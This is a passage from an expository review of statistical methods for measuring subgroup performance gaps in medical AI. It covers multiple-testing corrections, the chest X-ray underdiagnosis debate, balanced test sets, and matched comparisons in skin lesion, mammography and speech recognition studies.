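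The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each gap here needs p < 0.0006. The Holm–Bonferroni method gives the same protection with more power. It applies that limit only to the smallest p-value, then divides the significance level by 83 for the next smallest, by 82 for the one after, and so on, stopping at the first gap that misses its limit. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps reported as significant, rather than the chance of any false alarm.

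Each correction makes real gaps harder to detect. At a significance level of 0.0006, detecting the three-point gap takes about 6,800 scans per group instead of 2,900. An evaluator can avoid much of this increase by naming a few main comparisons in advance and presenting the rest as exploratory.

### "No significant gap" and "no gap"

A test that finds no significant gap may have had too few cases to detect one. Showing that performance is about equal in two groups requires an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the evaluator sets a margin, which is the largest gap that would be medically unimportant. The groups count as equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that margin. The interval is conventionally 90%, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

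With a margin of three percentage points, an FPR of 0.20 in both groups and 80% power, an equivalence test needs about 3,000 scans per group. A margin of one point needs about 27,000. Many test sets have too few scans from their smaller groups to show either a gap or its absence, so the accurate result for those groups is "undecided".

*Same Model, Different People* offers some evidence that undecided results are also unstable. It ran the same models under different numerical settings, such as lower-precision arithmetic, and checked whether each model's pass or fail verdict against a fairness limit of 0.05 changed. In one analysis, the verdict changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the confidence interval contained the limit, and in none of the 43 where it didn't. The researchers chose this split after seeing the data, and the verdicts drew on some of the same records, so the exact proportions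 mean little.

### meval

The free software toolbox *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) automates much of this work for medical imaging. It doesn't need access to the model. The user supplies a table of predictions, labels and patient details, and the program produces a report on every sufficiently large subgroup, including combinations such as women under 25.

The toolbox uses Wilson intervals for proportions and can bootstrap intervals for the other measures. To test a gap, it divides the observed difference by its uncertainty, then shuffles the group memberships many times and checks how often the same calculation gives a result at least as large. It then applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction.

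Comparing every subgroup with every other would produce a huge number of tests, so meval compares each with a complementary group that differs on every characteristic. For example, it compares women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. This introduces confounding, because a gap between the two groups could come from age or sex. An evaluator who wants to hold age constant needs a different comparison.

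Sutariya and Petersen applied the toolbox to skin images and to chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. On the skin images, accuracy differed significantly between subgroups, apparently because of prevalence, but AUC did not. For the X-rays, they kept one image per patient, which removes the problem of repeated scans, and built a test set of 1,757 images by sampling up to 35 positive cases for each of 11 labels in each of five racial groups. Specificity for "no finding" differed significantly between racial groups, but AUC did not.

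The AUC result is weak evidence of equal performance. With 35 "no finding" images and about 315 others per group, an AUC of 0.80 has a margin of error of roughly 0.09, so the difference between two groups has a margin of about 0.13. The test set was also balanced for labels but not for age. Sutariya and Petersen leave methods for separating the effects of confounders to future work, so the toolbox can show that a gap is larger than chance would produce, but not that it would remain among comparable patients.

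### KAISEN and silent failures

In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) examine when an audit fails without any sign of failure. Their procedure, also called KAISEN, sorts patients into subgroups, measures gaps, looks for a cause, adjusts the model's outputs and monitors the gaps over time. They tested it on simulated patients, 12,000 for each of 16 diseases, so that they could build in a disparity and know the right answer. The sizes of the gaps therefore don't show how large gaps are in real hospitals.

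They measured each gap as the larger of the differences in TPR and FPR between two subgroups, and compared it with the smallest gap that the data could reliably detect:

MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is a reference rate, which they set at 0.30, and n is the number of positive cases in the smallest subgroup. Some of the results, averaged over the 16 diseases, were:

| Characteristic | Positives in smallest subgroup | Largest gap | Smallest detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
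|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 9 | 0.274 | 0.60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 123 | 0.185 | 0.16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 30 | 0.113 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Disability | 112 | 0.095 | 0.17 | 16 of 16 |

Race had a larger gap than food security but reached significance less often, because its smallest subgroup had so few positives. The age gap was never significant, but the data could reliably detect only a gap about three times as large. A report of "no significant disparity" for age could therefore mean either that the model was fair or that the test was too weak. Across the 15 characteristics tested, the size of the gap had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the number of significant results. Dividing each gap by the smallest gap the data could reliably detect raised the correlation to 0.78.

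The minimum is only a rough guide. The disability gap was significant for every disease even though it was below the minimum, perhaps because the formula ignores the negative cases, which also contribute to the test. The paper's separate power table is also inconsistent. For 8,000 patients per group, it gives 73% power to detect a gap of 0.05 but lists 0.016 as the smallest detectable gap.

The search for a cause changes the inputs thought to stand in for group membership and measures how much the predictions move. With the right inputs and one cause at a time, it classified all 144 simulated cases correctly. Roy and colleagues then gave it unrelated inputs in 48 cases where the model did cause a disparity. Without any warning, it reported no material disparity in 36 of them and attributed the disparity to the labels in the other 12. They recommend publishing the inputs examined next to any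 such verdict, and the number of positives and the smallest detectable gap next to any test result.

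## The chest X-ray case: from reported underdiagnosis to balanced test sets

In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported that chest X-ray models missed disease more often in women, young people, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid. Critics replied in 2022 that differences between the groups in the test data could have produced the same figures. In 2023, some of those critics tested this explanation with balanced test sets. The difference in false positive rate between Black and White patients almost disappeared for the "no finding" label but mostly remained for pleural effusion.

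### The 2021 study

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, a widely used image-recognition network, on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 separately, and on all three combined (707,626 images from 129,819 patients). They randomly divided each collection into training, validation and test images, keeping all of a patient's images in the same part. The MIMIC-CXR test set had 36,421 images. They trained each network five times from different random starting points and averaged the error rates. The networks received only the images, not the patients' details.

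They measured underdiagnosis by the false positive rate (FPR) for "no finding". They compared this rate between age groups and between the sexes in every collection, but between racial and insurance groups only in MIMIC-CXR.

In MIMIC-CXR, the FPR was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients with Medicaid. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. For example, Hispanic women had a higher FPR than White women, and patients under 20 who were also female, Black or covered by Medicaid had the highest rates. In CheXpert, women and patients aged 20 to 40 had the highest rates.

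ChestX-ray14 differed in that underdiagnosis rates were highest among men and patients over 80. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest that small sample sizes may be partly responsible. They also point out that the NIH hospital admits only patients with an illness its researchers are studying, and that the dataset's labels were produced by different software. Its "no finding" label also means the absence of a different set of diseases.

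The study's main argument concerns the false negative rate (FNR), which is one minus the TPR. For "no finding", the FNR is the share of healthy patients' images that the model calls abnormal, so it measures overdiagnosis. Groups with a higher FPR generally had a lower FNR, whereas more mistakes of every kind on a group's images would raise both rates for that group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues considered this pattern "consistent only with selective algorithmic underdiagnosis". They noted that doctors are already known to underdiagnose some of these groups, and warned that a model trained on doctors' reports could amplify the problem.

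The pattern was different for a third measure, the share of patients the model called healthy who actually had an abnormality. This share tended to be lower for women than for men, and lower for young people than for old people. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues attribute this to prevalence, since fewer young people are ill and so fewer of the model's "healthy" predictions for them are wrong.

They left patients with Medicare out of the insurance comparison because age heavily confounds it. Age may also affect the figure for Medicaid patients, whom they kept in. If Medicaid patients are younger than those with other insurance, and young patients have a higher FPR whatever their insurance, the Medicaid group will have a higher FPR. Age could affect the comparison by race in the same way, because Black patients in MIMIC-CXR are on average about five years younger than White patients.

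*Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) reports that "no finding" is 17 percentage points less common among MIMIC-CXR images from patients aged 60 or over than among those from younger patients. The paper's overall figures imply shares of about 25% and 42%, respectively. Pleural effusion is more common in the older group, at 30% compared with 17% in the younger group.

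Error rates also vary with age. *CheXclusion* (2020), an earlier study by the same team, found that the TPR for "no finding" in CheXpert differed by 0.60 between the age groups with the highest and lowest values, the largest age gap for any label. The gap is probably inflated by small numbers, because patients under 20 supply less than 1% of CheXpert's images, but it is still many times larger than the racial gaps in dispute, which are only a few points.

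### Two readings of the same shift

In their 2022 comment, Bernhardt and colleagues interpreted the opposite movements of FPR and FNR differently. A lower FNR means a higher TPR, so the groups in question had both a higher FPR and a higher TPR. This happens when a group's scores are higher overall and all groups share one threshold. Bernhardt and colleagues argued that differences in age and disease between the groups would produce this pattern.

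As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a model predicts "no finding" for 90% of young and 70% of old patients who have that label, and for 30% of young and 15% of old patients who don't. The rates for each age group are the same in Groups A and B, but 20% of Group A and 60% of Group B are young, both among patients with the label and among those without it.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
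| FPR (underdiagnosis) | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| TPR | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| FNR (overdiagnosis) | 0.26 | 0.18 |

Group B has more underdiagnosis and less overdiagnosis, even though the model treats patients of the same age alike. This inverse relationship rules out the possibility that the model makes more errors of both kinds in Group B, but it could come from either bias against Group B or higher "no finding" scores for young patients.

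Bernhardt and colleagues supported their argument with the CheXpert label frequencies given earlier. In every racial group, "no finding" was more common among women under 40 than among older women, and most common among young Black women, at 21%. They expected these differences to contribute to the higher FPR, which appeared mainly in young patients.

The difference in prevalence shifts TPR or FPR only if the model also gives higher "no finding" scores to young patients, or to some other group in which the label is common. There is some evidence that models do this. When Glocker and colleagues plotted the outputs of their CheXpert model, younger patients clustered towards "no finding".

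The two teams also disagreed about how much the cause of a gap matters. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues maintained that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when prevalence differs, because a group whose illnesses the model misses more often is at a disadvantage whatever the reason. Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledged that the consequences for patients could be equally harmful, but argued that developers need to know the cause to choose a remedy. Resampling, reweighting the training data or adjusting thresholds can correct for differences in age and prevalence, but not for doctors' systematic mislabelling of one group. They added that mislabelled test data could hide a model's bias or make a fair model look biased. They did not claim that the 2021 models were fair.

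In a second comment in the same journal, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias by machine learning algorithms*, Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022) argued, according to Lotfinia and colleagues, that researchers must account for confounders before attributing a difference to a group.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied to both comments. According to *Diagnosis*, a news item by Lee (2022) in the trade magazine *The Pathologist*, they accepted several points, including those about prevalence shift, training on biased data and the use of software to assign "no finding". They maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before using such models in hospitals. Both sides thus accepted that composition could contribute to the gaps, but the exchange did not settle how much.

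### Results on balanced test sets

Glocker and colleagues, including the three people who wrote the first comment, measured this for race. They trained a DenseNet-121 at each hospital and scored it on the original test set and on a version resampled to balance race, age and prevalence. Each cell below gives the result on the original test set, then on the balanced one.

| | TPR, White | TPR, Black | FPR, White | FPR, Black |
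|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No finding", CheXpert | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.23 / 0.20 |
| "No finding", MIMIC-CXR | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.19 / 0.20 | 0.25 / 0.21 |
| Pleural effusion, CheXpert | 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.16 / 0.18 |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | 0.84 / 0.85 | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.22 / 0.22 | 0.15 / 0.16 |

In the original test sets, Black patients had a higher FPR and a higher TPR for "no finding", matching the 2021 pattern. After balancing, the FPR gap between Black and White patients fell from three points to zero in CheXpert and from six points to one in MIMIC-CXR. A three-point TPR gap remained in MIMIC-CXR, where the model correctly labelled healthy Black patients slightly more often than healthy White patients. Asian patients had a lower FPR than White patients in the original MIMIC-CXR set (0.17 against 0.19), and this gap also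 shrank to one point after balancing.

Age alone probably doesn't account for the whole change in Boston. If ages roughly follow a bell curve with the published means and spreads, about 48% of Black patients' test scans and 35% of White patients' come from people under 60. For that difference to produce a five-point gap, the model's FPR would have to be about 40 points higher for patients under 60 than for those over 60. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested a different model on MIMIC-CXR and found a difference of only about 20 points, even between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80.

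The mix of diseases may explain some of the remaining gap. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that ill patients whom their model classified as healthy were more likely than ill patients in general to have a lung lesion and less likely to have a pleural effusion. In Glocker and colleagues' Boston test set, effusion appears on 38% of White patients' abnormal scans and 26% of Black patients'. If the model rarely classifies a scan with an effusion as healthy, this difference raises Black patients' FPR for "no finding". Resampling to equalise the rates of effusion as well as "no finding" would remove that part of the gap.

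Sutariya and Petersen's MIMIC-CXR test set provides a partial check on this idea. Its racial groups had a much more similar mix of diseases, though their ages were not matched, and specificity for "no finding" still differed significantly between them. Making the disease mix more similar was therefore not enough to remove the gap, but the result doesn't show whether the gap was due to age or something else.

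For pleural effusion, resampling the test sets to balance age and prevalence changed little. Black patients' TPR remained six points below White patients' in CheXpert and five points below in MIMIC-CXR, so the models missed five or six more of every hundred effusions in Black patients than in White patients. Black patients' FPR was also lower, by three points in CheXpert and six in MIMIC-CXR.

Glocker and colleagues concluded that their models were worse at detecting effusion in Black patients, but only the CheXpert results support this. In the balanced CheXpert test set, Youden's J was 0.54 for Black patients and 0.57 for White patients, and the AUCs were 0.85 and 0.87. The difference in J could be due to chance, since its margin of error would be about 0.035 even if every scan were independent. In MIMIC-CXR, J was 0.64 for Black patients and 0.63 for White patients, and the AUCs were 0.90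 and 0.89. The model there separated ill from healthy patients about equally well in both groups, but the shared threshold was in effect stricter for Black patients. The evidence that the models had a lower TPR for Black patients at both hospitals is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they were worse at recognising the disease in those patients.

Balancing also opened a gap between the sexes. In the original CheXpert test set, the TPR for "no finding" was 0.79 for both women and men. In the balanced set, it was 0.78 for women and 0.82 for men, with an FPR of 0.20 for both. Glocker and colleagues had balanced the racial groups but not the sexes, so men and women could still differ in age. The resampling also raised Black patients' share of the "no finding" scans from 9% to about a third, which gave their scans more weight in the results.

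Giving the racial groups equal weight reduces the 3,316 "no finding" scans to an effective sample of about 1,600. Matching ages and accounting for repeated scans may reduce it further. The difference between the sexes therefore has a margin of error of at least about four points. The gap may be due to chance, to a real difference that the original mix of patients hid, or to an imbalance that the resampling introduced. An evaluator would have to balance men against women to find out which.

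Glocker and colleagues did not examine several of the 2021 findings. Their samples contain only White, Asian and Black patients, so they provide no evidence about the higher FPR in Hispanic patients. The researchers also did not compare insurance types or age groups.

Other studies support the view that the "no finding" gap between Black and White patients mainly reflects where the threshold falls on each group's scores. In the balanced MIMIC-CXR set, the AUC was 0.84 for White patients and 0.86 for Black patients. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) also found lower specificity and higher recall for Black patients than for White patients in MIMIC-CXR, but no significant difference in AUC or calibration error. It found a much larger AUC difference between age groups, with every model doing much worse on older patients.

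### Swapping the training sets

Glocker and colleagues also tested whether the gaps came from the training data by running the Boston model on Stanford's patients and the Stanford model on Boston's. The two datasets differ considerably in racial mix and in how common "no finding" is. If a model's behaviour came from peculiarities of one hospital's data, the gaps should have changed when the model was tested on the other hospital's patients.

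| Tested on | Trained on | "No finding" FPR, White / Black | Effusion TPR, White / Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | CheXpert | 0.20 / 0.23 | 0.77 / 0.71 |
| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 0.20 / 0.23 | 0.74 / 0.69 |
| MIMIC-CXR | MIMIC-CXR | 0.19 / 0.25 | 0.84 / 0.79 |
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | 0.19 / 0.25 | 0.82 / 0.75 |

The gaps hardly changed. For "no finding", both models had an FPR gap of three points on Stanford's patients and six points on Boston's. Glocker and colleagues took this as a sign that the make-up of the test sets, rather than model bias, might be causing the gaps.

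The swap does make some explanations less likely. For example, a shortage of Black patients in the Stanford training data can't explain why a model trained in Boston shows the same gap on Stanford's patients. The size of the "no finding" gap also depended on where the researchers tested the model, not where they trained it, which is what we would expect from a composition effect.

But the two hospitals have a lot in common. In both collections, similar software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, using the same 14 categories. If doctors at both hospitals recorded disease less often in Black patients than in others with the same signs of illness, or if the software missed it more often in Black patients' reports, both models could learn the same error. Black patients in both collections are also younger and more often have the "no finding" label, so both models could learn to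 associate features of their X-rays with health. Moving a model between the hospitals would not expose either problem. The two models also had the same architecture.

The results for effusion show the limits of this inference. Most of the TPR gap remained after Glocker and colleagues balanced the test sets, so differences in age and prevalence were apparently not its main cause. Yet the gap also persisted when they swapped the training sets. Since a gap can persist after the swap whether or not balancing removes it, the swap alone provides little evidence about whether test-set composition caused the gap.

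Glocker and colleagues did not score the swapped models on the balanced test sets, which would have been a more informative experiment. To test for a shared labelling bias, researchers would need labels from a different source, such as radiologists who read the images without seeing the original reports. ChestX-ray14 uses different labelling software, and this could be why it showed a different pattern of gaps in the 2021 study. But the hospital's unusual patients could also explain the difference, and the collection doesn't record race.

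Lotfinia and colleagues tested a much wider range of models. Their 117 chest X-ray classifiers covered 13 labels, excluding "no finding", and used nine different encoders, the networks that turn an image into numerical features. The racial difference in FPR was significant in 107 models at one hospital, with a median of 12 extra false positives per 100 images without the label. At the other hospital, it was significant in 54 models, with a median of 6.

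They found the same pattern in 299 more models, including some with encoders trained on racially balanced data and some with an untrained encoder that had random weights. The gap therefore doesn't depend on a particular encoder or how it was trained. But every classifier still learned from the hospitals' labels, so this larger experiment doesn't rule out a shared labelling bias either.

### Foundation models

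Later studies tested whether large pretrained foundation models have the same gaps. In 2023, Glocker and colleagues examined one that Sellergren and colleagues had trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. Users could submit an image and receive its features, but could not alter the model. Glocker and colleagues used these features to train three classifiers of increasing complexity. They then compared these classifiers with the DenseNet-121 from their earlier paper on a balanced CheXpert test set.

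For each model, they compared Youden's J in a subgroup with the model's average over all subgroups. With the foundation model's features, J for "no finding" was 6.8% to 7.8% below average in women, and J for pleural effusion was 10.7% to 11.6% below average in Black patients. The balanced results from the earlier paper imply corresponding shortfalls of only about 3% and 5% for the DenseNet. The classifiers built on the foundation model also performed worse overall, particularly at detecting an enlarged heart.

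Both kinds of model were tested on the same balanced test set, so its composition can't be the only reason one had larger gaps, though it could still contribute. For example, if Black patients' effusions were smaller, a model that was poor at detecting small effusions would have a larger racial gap than one that detected them well, even if neither responded to race. The comparison is also confounded by training, because the researchers trained the whole DenseNet on CheXpert but could train only the final classifier on top of the foundation model. They acknowledge that this may partly explain the results.

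Yang and colleagues studied CheXzero, a vision-language model trained without disease labels on MIMIC-CXR images and their reports. To test for pneumonia, they compared how well an image matched the phrases "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia". In MIMIC-CXR, women, patients aged 18 to 40 and Black patients had a higher FPR and a lower FNR for "no finding", as in the 2021 study.

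They did not control for age or prevalence when comparing racial groups, although their own tests found significant differences in prevalence between groups. They selected 480 images with equal numbers from each age, sex and racial group, but used them only to test how well the model and radiologists could identify those characteristics. The disease results therefore don't show whether the racial gaps would remain among patients of similar ages. The subgroup sizes they report for MIMIC-CXR match those of the whole collection, so the evaluation probably included images CheXzero had trained on.

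Yang and colleagues found especially large age gaps in PadChest, a Spanish collection. They examined 48 findings for which the model had an AUC of at least 0.7. For 45 of them, the FNR differed by more than 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and patients over 80. For 31, it differed by more than five points between the sexes. Some of these estimates are based on few cases. The age gap for tracheostomy tubes was 100 points, but the finding appeared on only 163 images across all ages.

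Their comparison with doctors is more useful for judging the role of composition. The researchers tested three radiologists and the model on the same 666 CheXpert images and scored both against labels from radiologists. The model had larger gaps in FNR than the radiologists for three conditions, including pleural effusion. Age and prevalence were the same for both, so they can't fully explain why the model's gaps were larger. The threshold may explain part of the difference. The radiologists made their own trade-off between missed disease and false alarms, while the model's cut-off was fixed, and a different cut-off could have changed its gaps.

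The comparison also relies on few images. Black patients supply about 5% of CheXpert's images, which would be roughly 36 of the 666, and only images from patients with the condition count towards the FNR. The published p-values are as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, far lower than so few images could plausibly produce. They probably come from comparing 1,000 bootstrap resamples as if they were separate observations, which would exaggerate the strength of the evidence.

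Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, asked whether the way developers adapt a foundation model affects its performance gaps between subgroups. They left Rad-DINO, a chest X-ray model trained without labels, unchanged and trained a linear classifier, a small neural network or an "attention pooling" module on top of it. The attention pooling module combines features from four of Rad-DINO's layers. They tested all three methods on MIMIC-CXR for eight labels and compared subgroups by race, sex and the direction of the X-ray.

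Attention pooling gave the highest AUC for every label. For pneumonia, the AUC was 0.791 with the linear classifier, 0.812 with the small network and 0.855 with attention pooling. But the gaps between subgroups did not shrink consistently. Attention pooling narrowed the racial gaps for lung lesions and widened those for pneumonia.

Gupta and colleagues resampled the test set so that the subgroups had equal representation while disease prevalence stayed the same. They state that differences in AUC can then be attributed to "model behaviour rather than a prevalence skew in the dataset". But a difference in prevalence alone would not have affected the AUC, as Sutariya and Petersen also note, so comparing AUCs did not require balancing prevalence.

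The AUC does depend on which ill and healthy patients the model has to tell apart. In the earlier example of a model that used only age, two groups with the same prevalence and overall age mix had AUCs of 0.80 and 0.50, because age was related to illness differently in each. Gupta and colleagues extracted patients' ages from the records, but their description of the resampling doesn't mention matching on age. They cite Glocker and colleagues' procedure, which did control for age, so they may have done the same. Even with ages matched, differences in severity and other illnesses could produce a gap. This problem is worse for comparisons between X-ray views, because hospitals often use the front-to-back view for patients who are too ill to stand.

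The study's comparison of the three adaptation methods is better supported than the claim about the cause of the gaps, because all three were tested on the same images. A change in the gap from one method to another must therefore involve the model, although the mix of patients may still affect its size. The study reports only the AUC, whereas the 2021 dispute concerned error rates at a shared threshold. A model could have equal AUCs for Black and White patients and still misclassify a larger share of ill Black patients than of ill White patients as healthy.

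## Matched comparisons in skin images, breast screening, speech and faces

Outside chest imaging, factors that confound group comparisons include how rare a skin cancer is, how dense the breast tissue is, which region a speaker comes from and how much hair a photograph shows. Researchers have controlled for some of these by matching and others by regression. After these adjustments, the gap between women and men in face recognition mostly disappeared, but the gap between Black and White speakers in speech recognition stayed large.

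### Skin lesions on light and dark skin

*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) presents a test set for comparing how well AI models recognise skin cancer on light and dark skin. It contains 656 photographs of lesions that doctors at Stanford's clinics biopsied between 2010 and 2020, so the labels come from laboratory examination of the tissue. The researchers graded skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest).

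For each lesion on dark skin (V or VI), the researchers looked for one on light skin (I or II) with the same diagnosis, from a patient of the same sex and within ten years in age. Both diagnoses also had to fall within the same three-year period, because phone cameras improved over time. When no such lesion existed, they accepted one of a similar type that met most of the criteria. This gave 208 images of light skin (49 malignant) and 207 of dark skin (48 malignant). They did not match another 241 images, which show intermediate skin tones.

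They tested three existing models at the thresholds chosen during development and asked three dermatologists to judge the same photographs. Each cell gives the result for light skin, then dark skin.

| | AUC | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 / 0.55 | 0.41 / 0.12 | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 / 0.50 | 0.69 / 0.23 | 0.62 / 0.32 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 0.02 / 0.06 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
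| Dermatologists (majority vote) | 0.75 / 0.62 | 0.84 / 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.21 |

ModelDerm and DeepDerm missed far more cancers on dark skin, but they also raised fewer false alarms. The threshold was therefore effectively stricter for dark skin, as it was for pleural effusion in Black patients. AUCs were also lower on dark skin, but the published confidence intervals suggest that only HAM 10000's gap is clearly larger than chance would produce.

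The matching also left the two groups with similar numbers of malignant lesions but different mixes of cancer. Common cancers, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, make up 42 of the 49 malignant lesions on light skin but only 16 of the 48 on dark skin. The rest are rarer cancers, such as Kaposi sarcoma. The models and the dermatologists generally found rarer cancers harder to recognise, so part of the gap comes from the mix of cancers.

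The published rates are enough to work out how many common and rare cancers each model found, so the results can be standardised. The last column below recalculates the dark-skin results using the same mix of cancers as in light skin, where 86% were common.

| | TPR gap as published (points) | TPR gap with the same share of common cancers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 28 | 18 |
| DeepDerm | 46 | 40 |
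| Dermatologists | 44 | 26 |

The adjusted figures are imprecise because they depend heavily on 16 common cancers on dark skin. DeepDerm found 5 of those 16, compared with 30 of 42 on light skin, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. ModelDerm found 4 of the 16 on dark skin and 19 of the 42 on light skin, a difference that could be due to chance. Among common diseases alone, the AUC gap disappeared for ModelDerm (0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark) and for the dermatologists (0.80 and 0.81), but not for the other two models.

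Daneshjou and colleagues then trained DeepDerm and HAM 10000 further on part of the new set. On the held-out images, DeepDerm's AUC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and HAM 10000's rose to 0.74 and 0.77. They concluded that diverse training data can close the gap. But the added training images also included rare cancers, and most of the rare cancers in the matched groups were on dark skin, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of skin tone from the effect of disease.

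### Later work on skin tone and disease mix

Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, tested a Google model that chooses among 419 skin conditions. They used cases from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area and counted the model as correct if the reference diagnosis was among its first three suggestions. In a regression that also included the type of condition, case difficulty and image quality, they found no association between errors and age, sex or skin type, but several types of condition did predict errors. When they resampled the cases to match the mix of conditions in the model's development data, accuracy rose from 74% to 84% on photographs taken by clinicians and from 71% to 79% on those taken by patients.

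The finding on skin type is weak because only 63 cases came from patients recorded as having type V or VI skin. An accuracy of about 73% on 63 cases has a margin of error of 11 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate gap.

Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, reused the Stanford images to test four image models. They kept each model fixed and trained a simple classifier on its features. They then measured the gap in balanced accuracy (the average of TPR and specificity) between the best- and worst-scoring of the three skin-tone groups. The gaps ranged from 0.10 to 0.18. One model did worst on the lightest skin and another did worst on the darkest.

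Because a best-minus-worst gap can never be negative and each group had only 55 to 77 test images, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.1 even if a model performed equally well on all three groups. The comparison also includes the intermediate skin tones, which Daneshjou and colleagues had not matched. Kunwor and colleagues describe their skin-tone analysis as underpowered.

They found a much larger drop when the diseases changed. A model trained on skin cancers had a balanced accuracy of 0.62 on familiar cancers and 0.21 on a collection consisting mainly of other conditions. The skin-tone test used different categories, only benign and malignant, so the sizes of these effects aren't directly comparable. Still, both newer studies suggest that skin-tone comparisons need to match diagnoses closely. Neither had enough images of dark skin to rule out a gap. *Equity and Generalizability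 of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis from December 2025, found that the pooled AUC was 0.07 lower for darker skin than for lighter skin.

### False alarms in breast screening

Nguyen, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm*, studied only women without breast cancer. They selected 4,855 patients who had a negative three-dimensional mammogram and no cancer diagnosis in the following two years. About a quarter were White, a quarter Black and a quarter Asian, and 19% were Hispanic. An algorithm approved by the US Food and Drug Administration scored the mammograms, and the researchers counted every score above the vendor's threshold as a false positive.

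They used regression instead of matching. The regression estimated how the odds of a false positive varied with race and ethnicity, age or breast density while the other characteristics in the model stayed the same.

| | Compared with | Odds ratio for a false positive (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | White patients | 1.5 (1.2–1.8) |
| Asian patients | White patients | 0.7 (0.5–0.9) |
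| Aged 41 to 50 | Aged 51 to 60 | 0.6 (0.5–0.7) |
| Aged 71 to 80 | Aged 51 to 60 | 1.9 (1.5–2.5) |

If the algorithm flagged 10% of White patients, an odds ratio of 1.5 would mean that it flagged about 14% of Black patients of similar age and breast density. Since nobody in the study had cancer, differences in the prevalence or severity of cancers can't explain the gap. But it also means the study can't measure the TPR. If the algorithm gives Black women higher scores in general, it may also find more of their cancers.

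Benign lumps and earlier operations could also differ between the groups. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers women who had had breast surgery or had a small metal clip left from a biopsy. Its counts imply that the tool wrongly flagged 6.5% of White women and 8.6% of other women in the surgery group, and 6.1% and 9.8% in the clip group. These figures don't account for age, and women with false alarms were on average about four years older than those without. Adjusting for age could narrow or widen the racial gap, depending on which group was older.

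*Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examines a model that classifies small regions of a mammogram. Race and age were no longer significant predictors of false positives once the regression included other characteristics. Breast density remained significant, with relative risks of 1.9 and 2.5 for the two densest categories. Nguyen and colleagues also considered density but still found a racial difference. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the models and tasks differ and a predictor can lose significance when its estimate becomes less precise.

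The evidence that age matters is more consistent. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, researchers set the thresholds of three AI systems using women in one age band, then applied them to a population with a realistic age mix. Thresholds set on women aged 40 to 49 raised the FPR by 130%, 232% and 201%, while those set on women aged 50 to 69 raised it by 26% to 37%. Differences in age mix could therefore produce a considerable gap between racial groups here too.

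Small studies can't settle whether a racial gap remains. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* found no significant difference in sensitivity or specificity by age, race or breast density, but it included only 202 patients, all of whom later had a biopsy.

### Speech recognition for Black and White speakers

Speech recognition systems turn recordings into text. Researchers usually measure the errors in that text by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. One wrong word and one missing word in a ten-word sentence give a rate of 0.20.

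*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews. The researchers used propensity scores to match clips from Black and White speakers. Each score was a statistical model's estimate of the probability that a clip came from a Black speaker, given the speaker's age and gender and the length of the clip. The researchers paired clips whose scores were within 0.001 of each other, which left 2,141 clips from 73 Black speakers and 2,141 from 42 White speakers.

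The average word error rate across the five systems was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for White speakers. More than half the words were wrong in the transcripts of 23% of Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of White speakers' clips. The paper doesn't report the gap before matching.

Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, object that this procedure balanced age and gender separately but not in combination. But a different mix of men and women, at least, can't explain the result. The error rate was 0.41 for Black men, 0.30 for Black women, 0.21 for White men and 0.17 for White women, so any mix of Black men and women would have a higher rate than any mix of White men and women.

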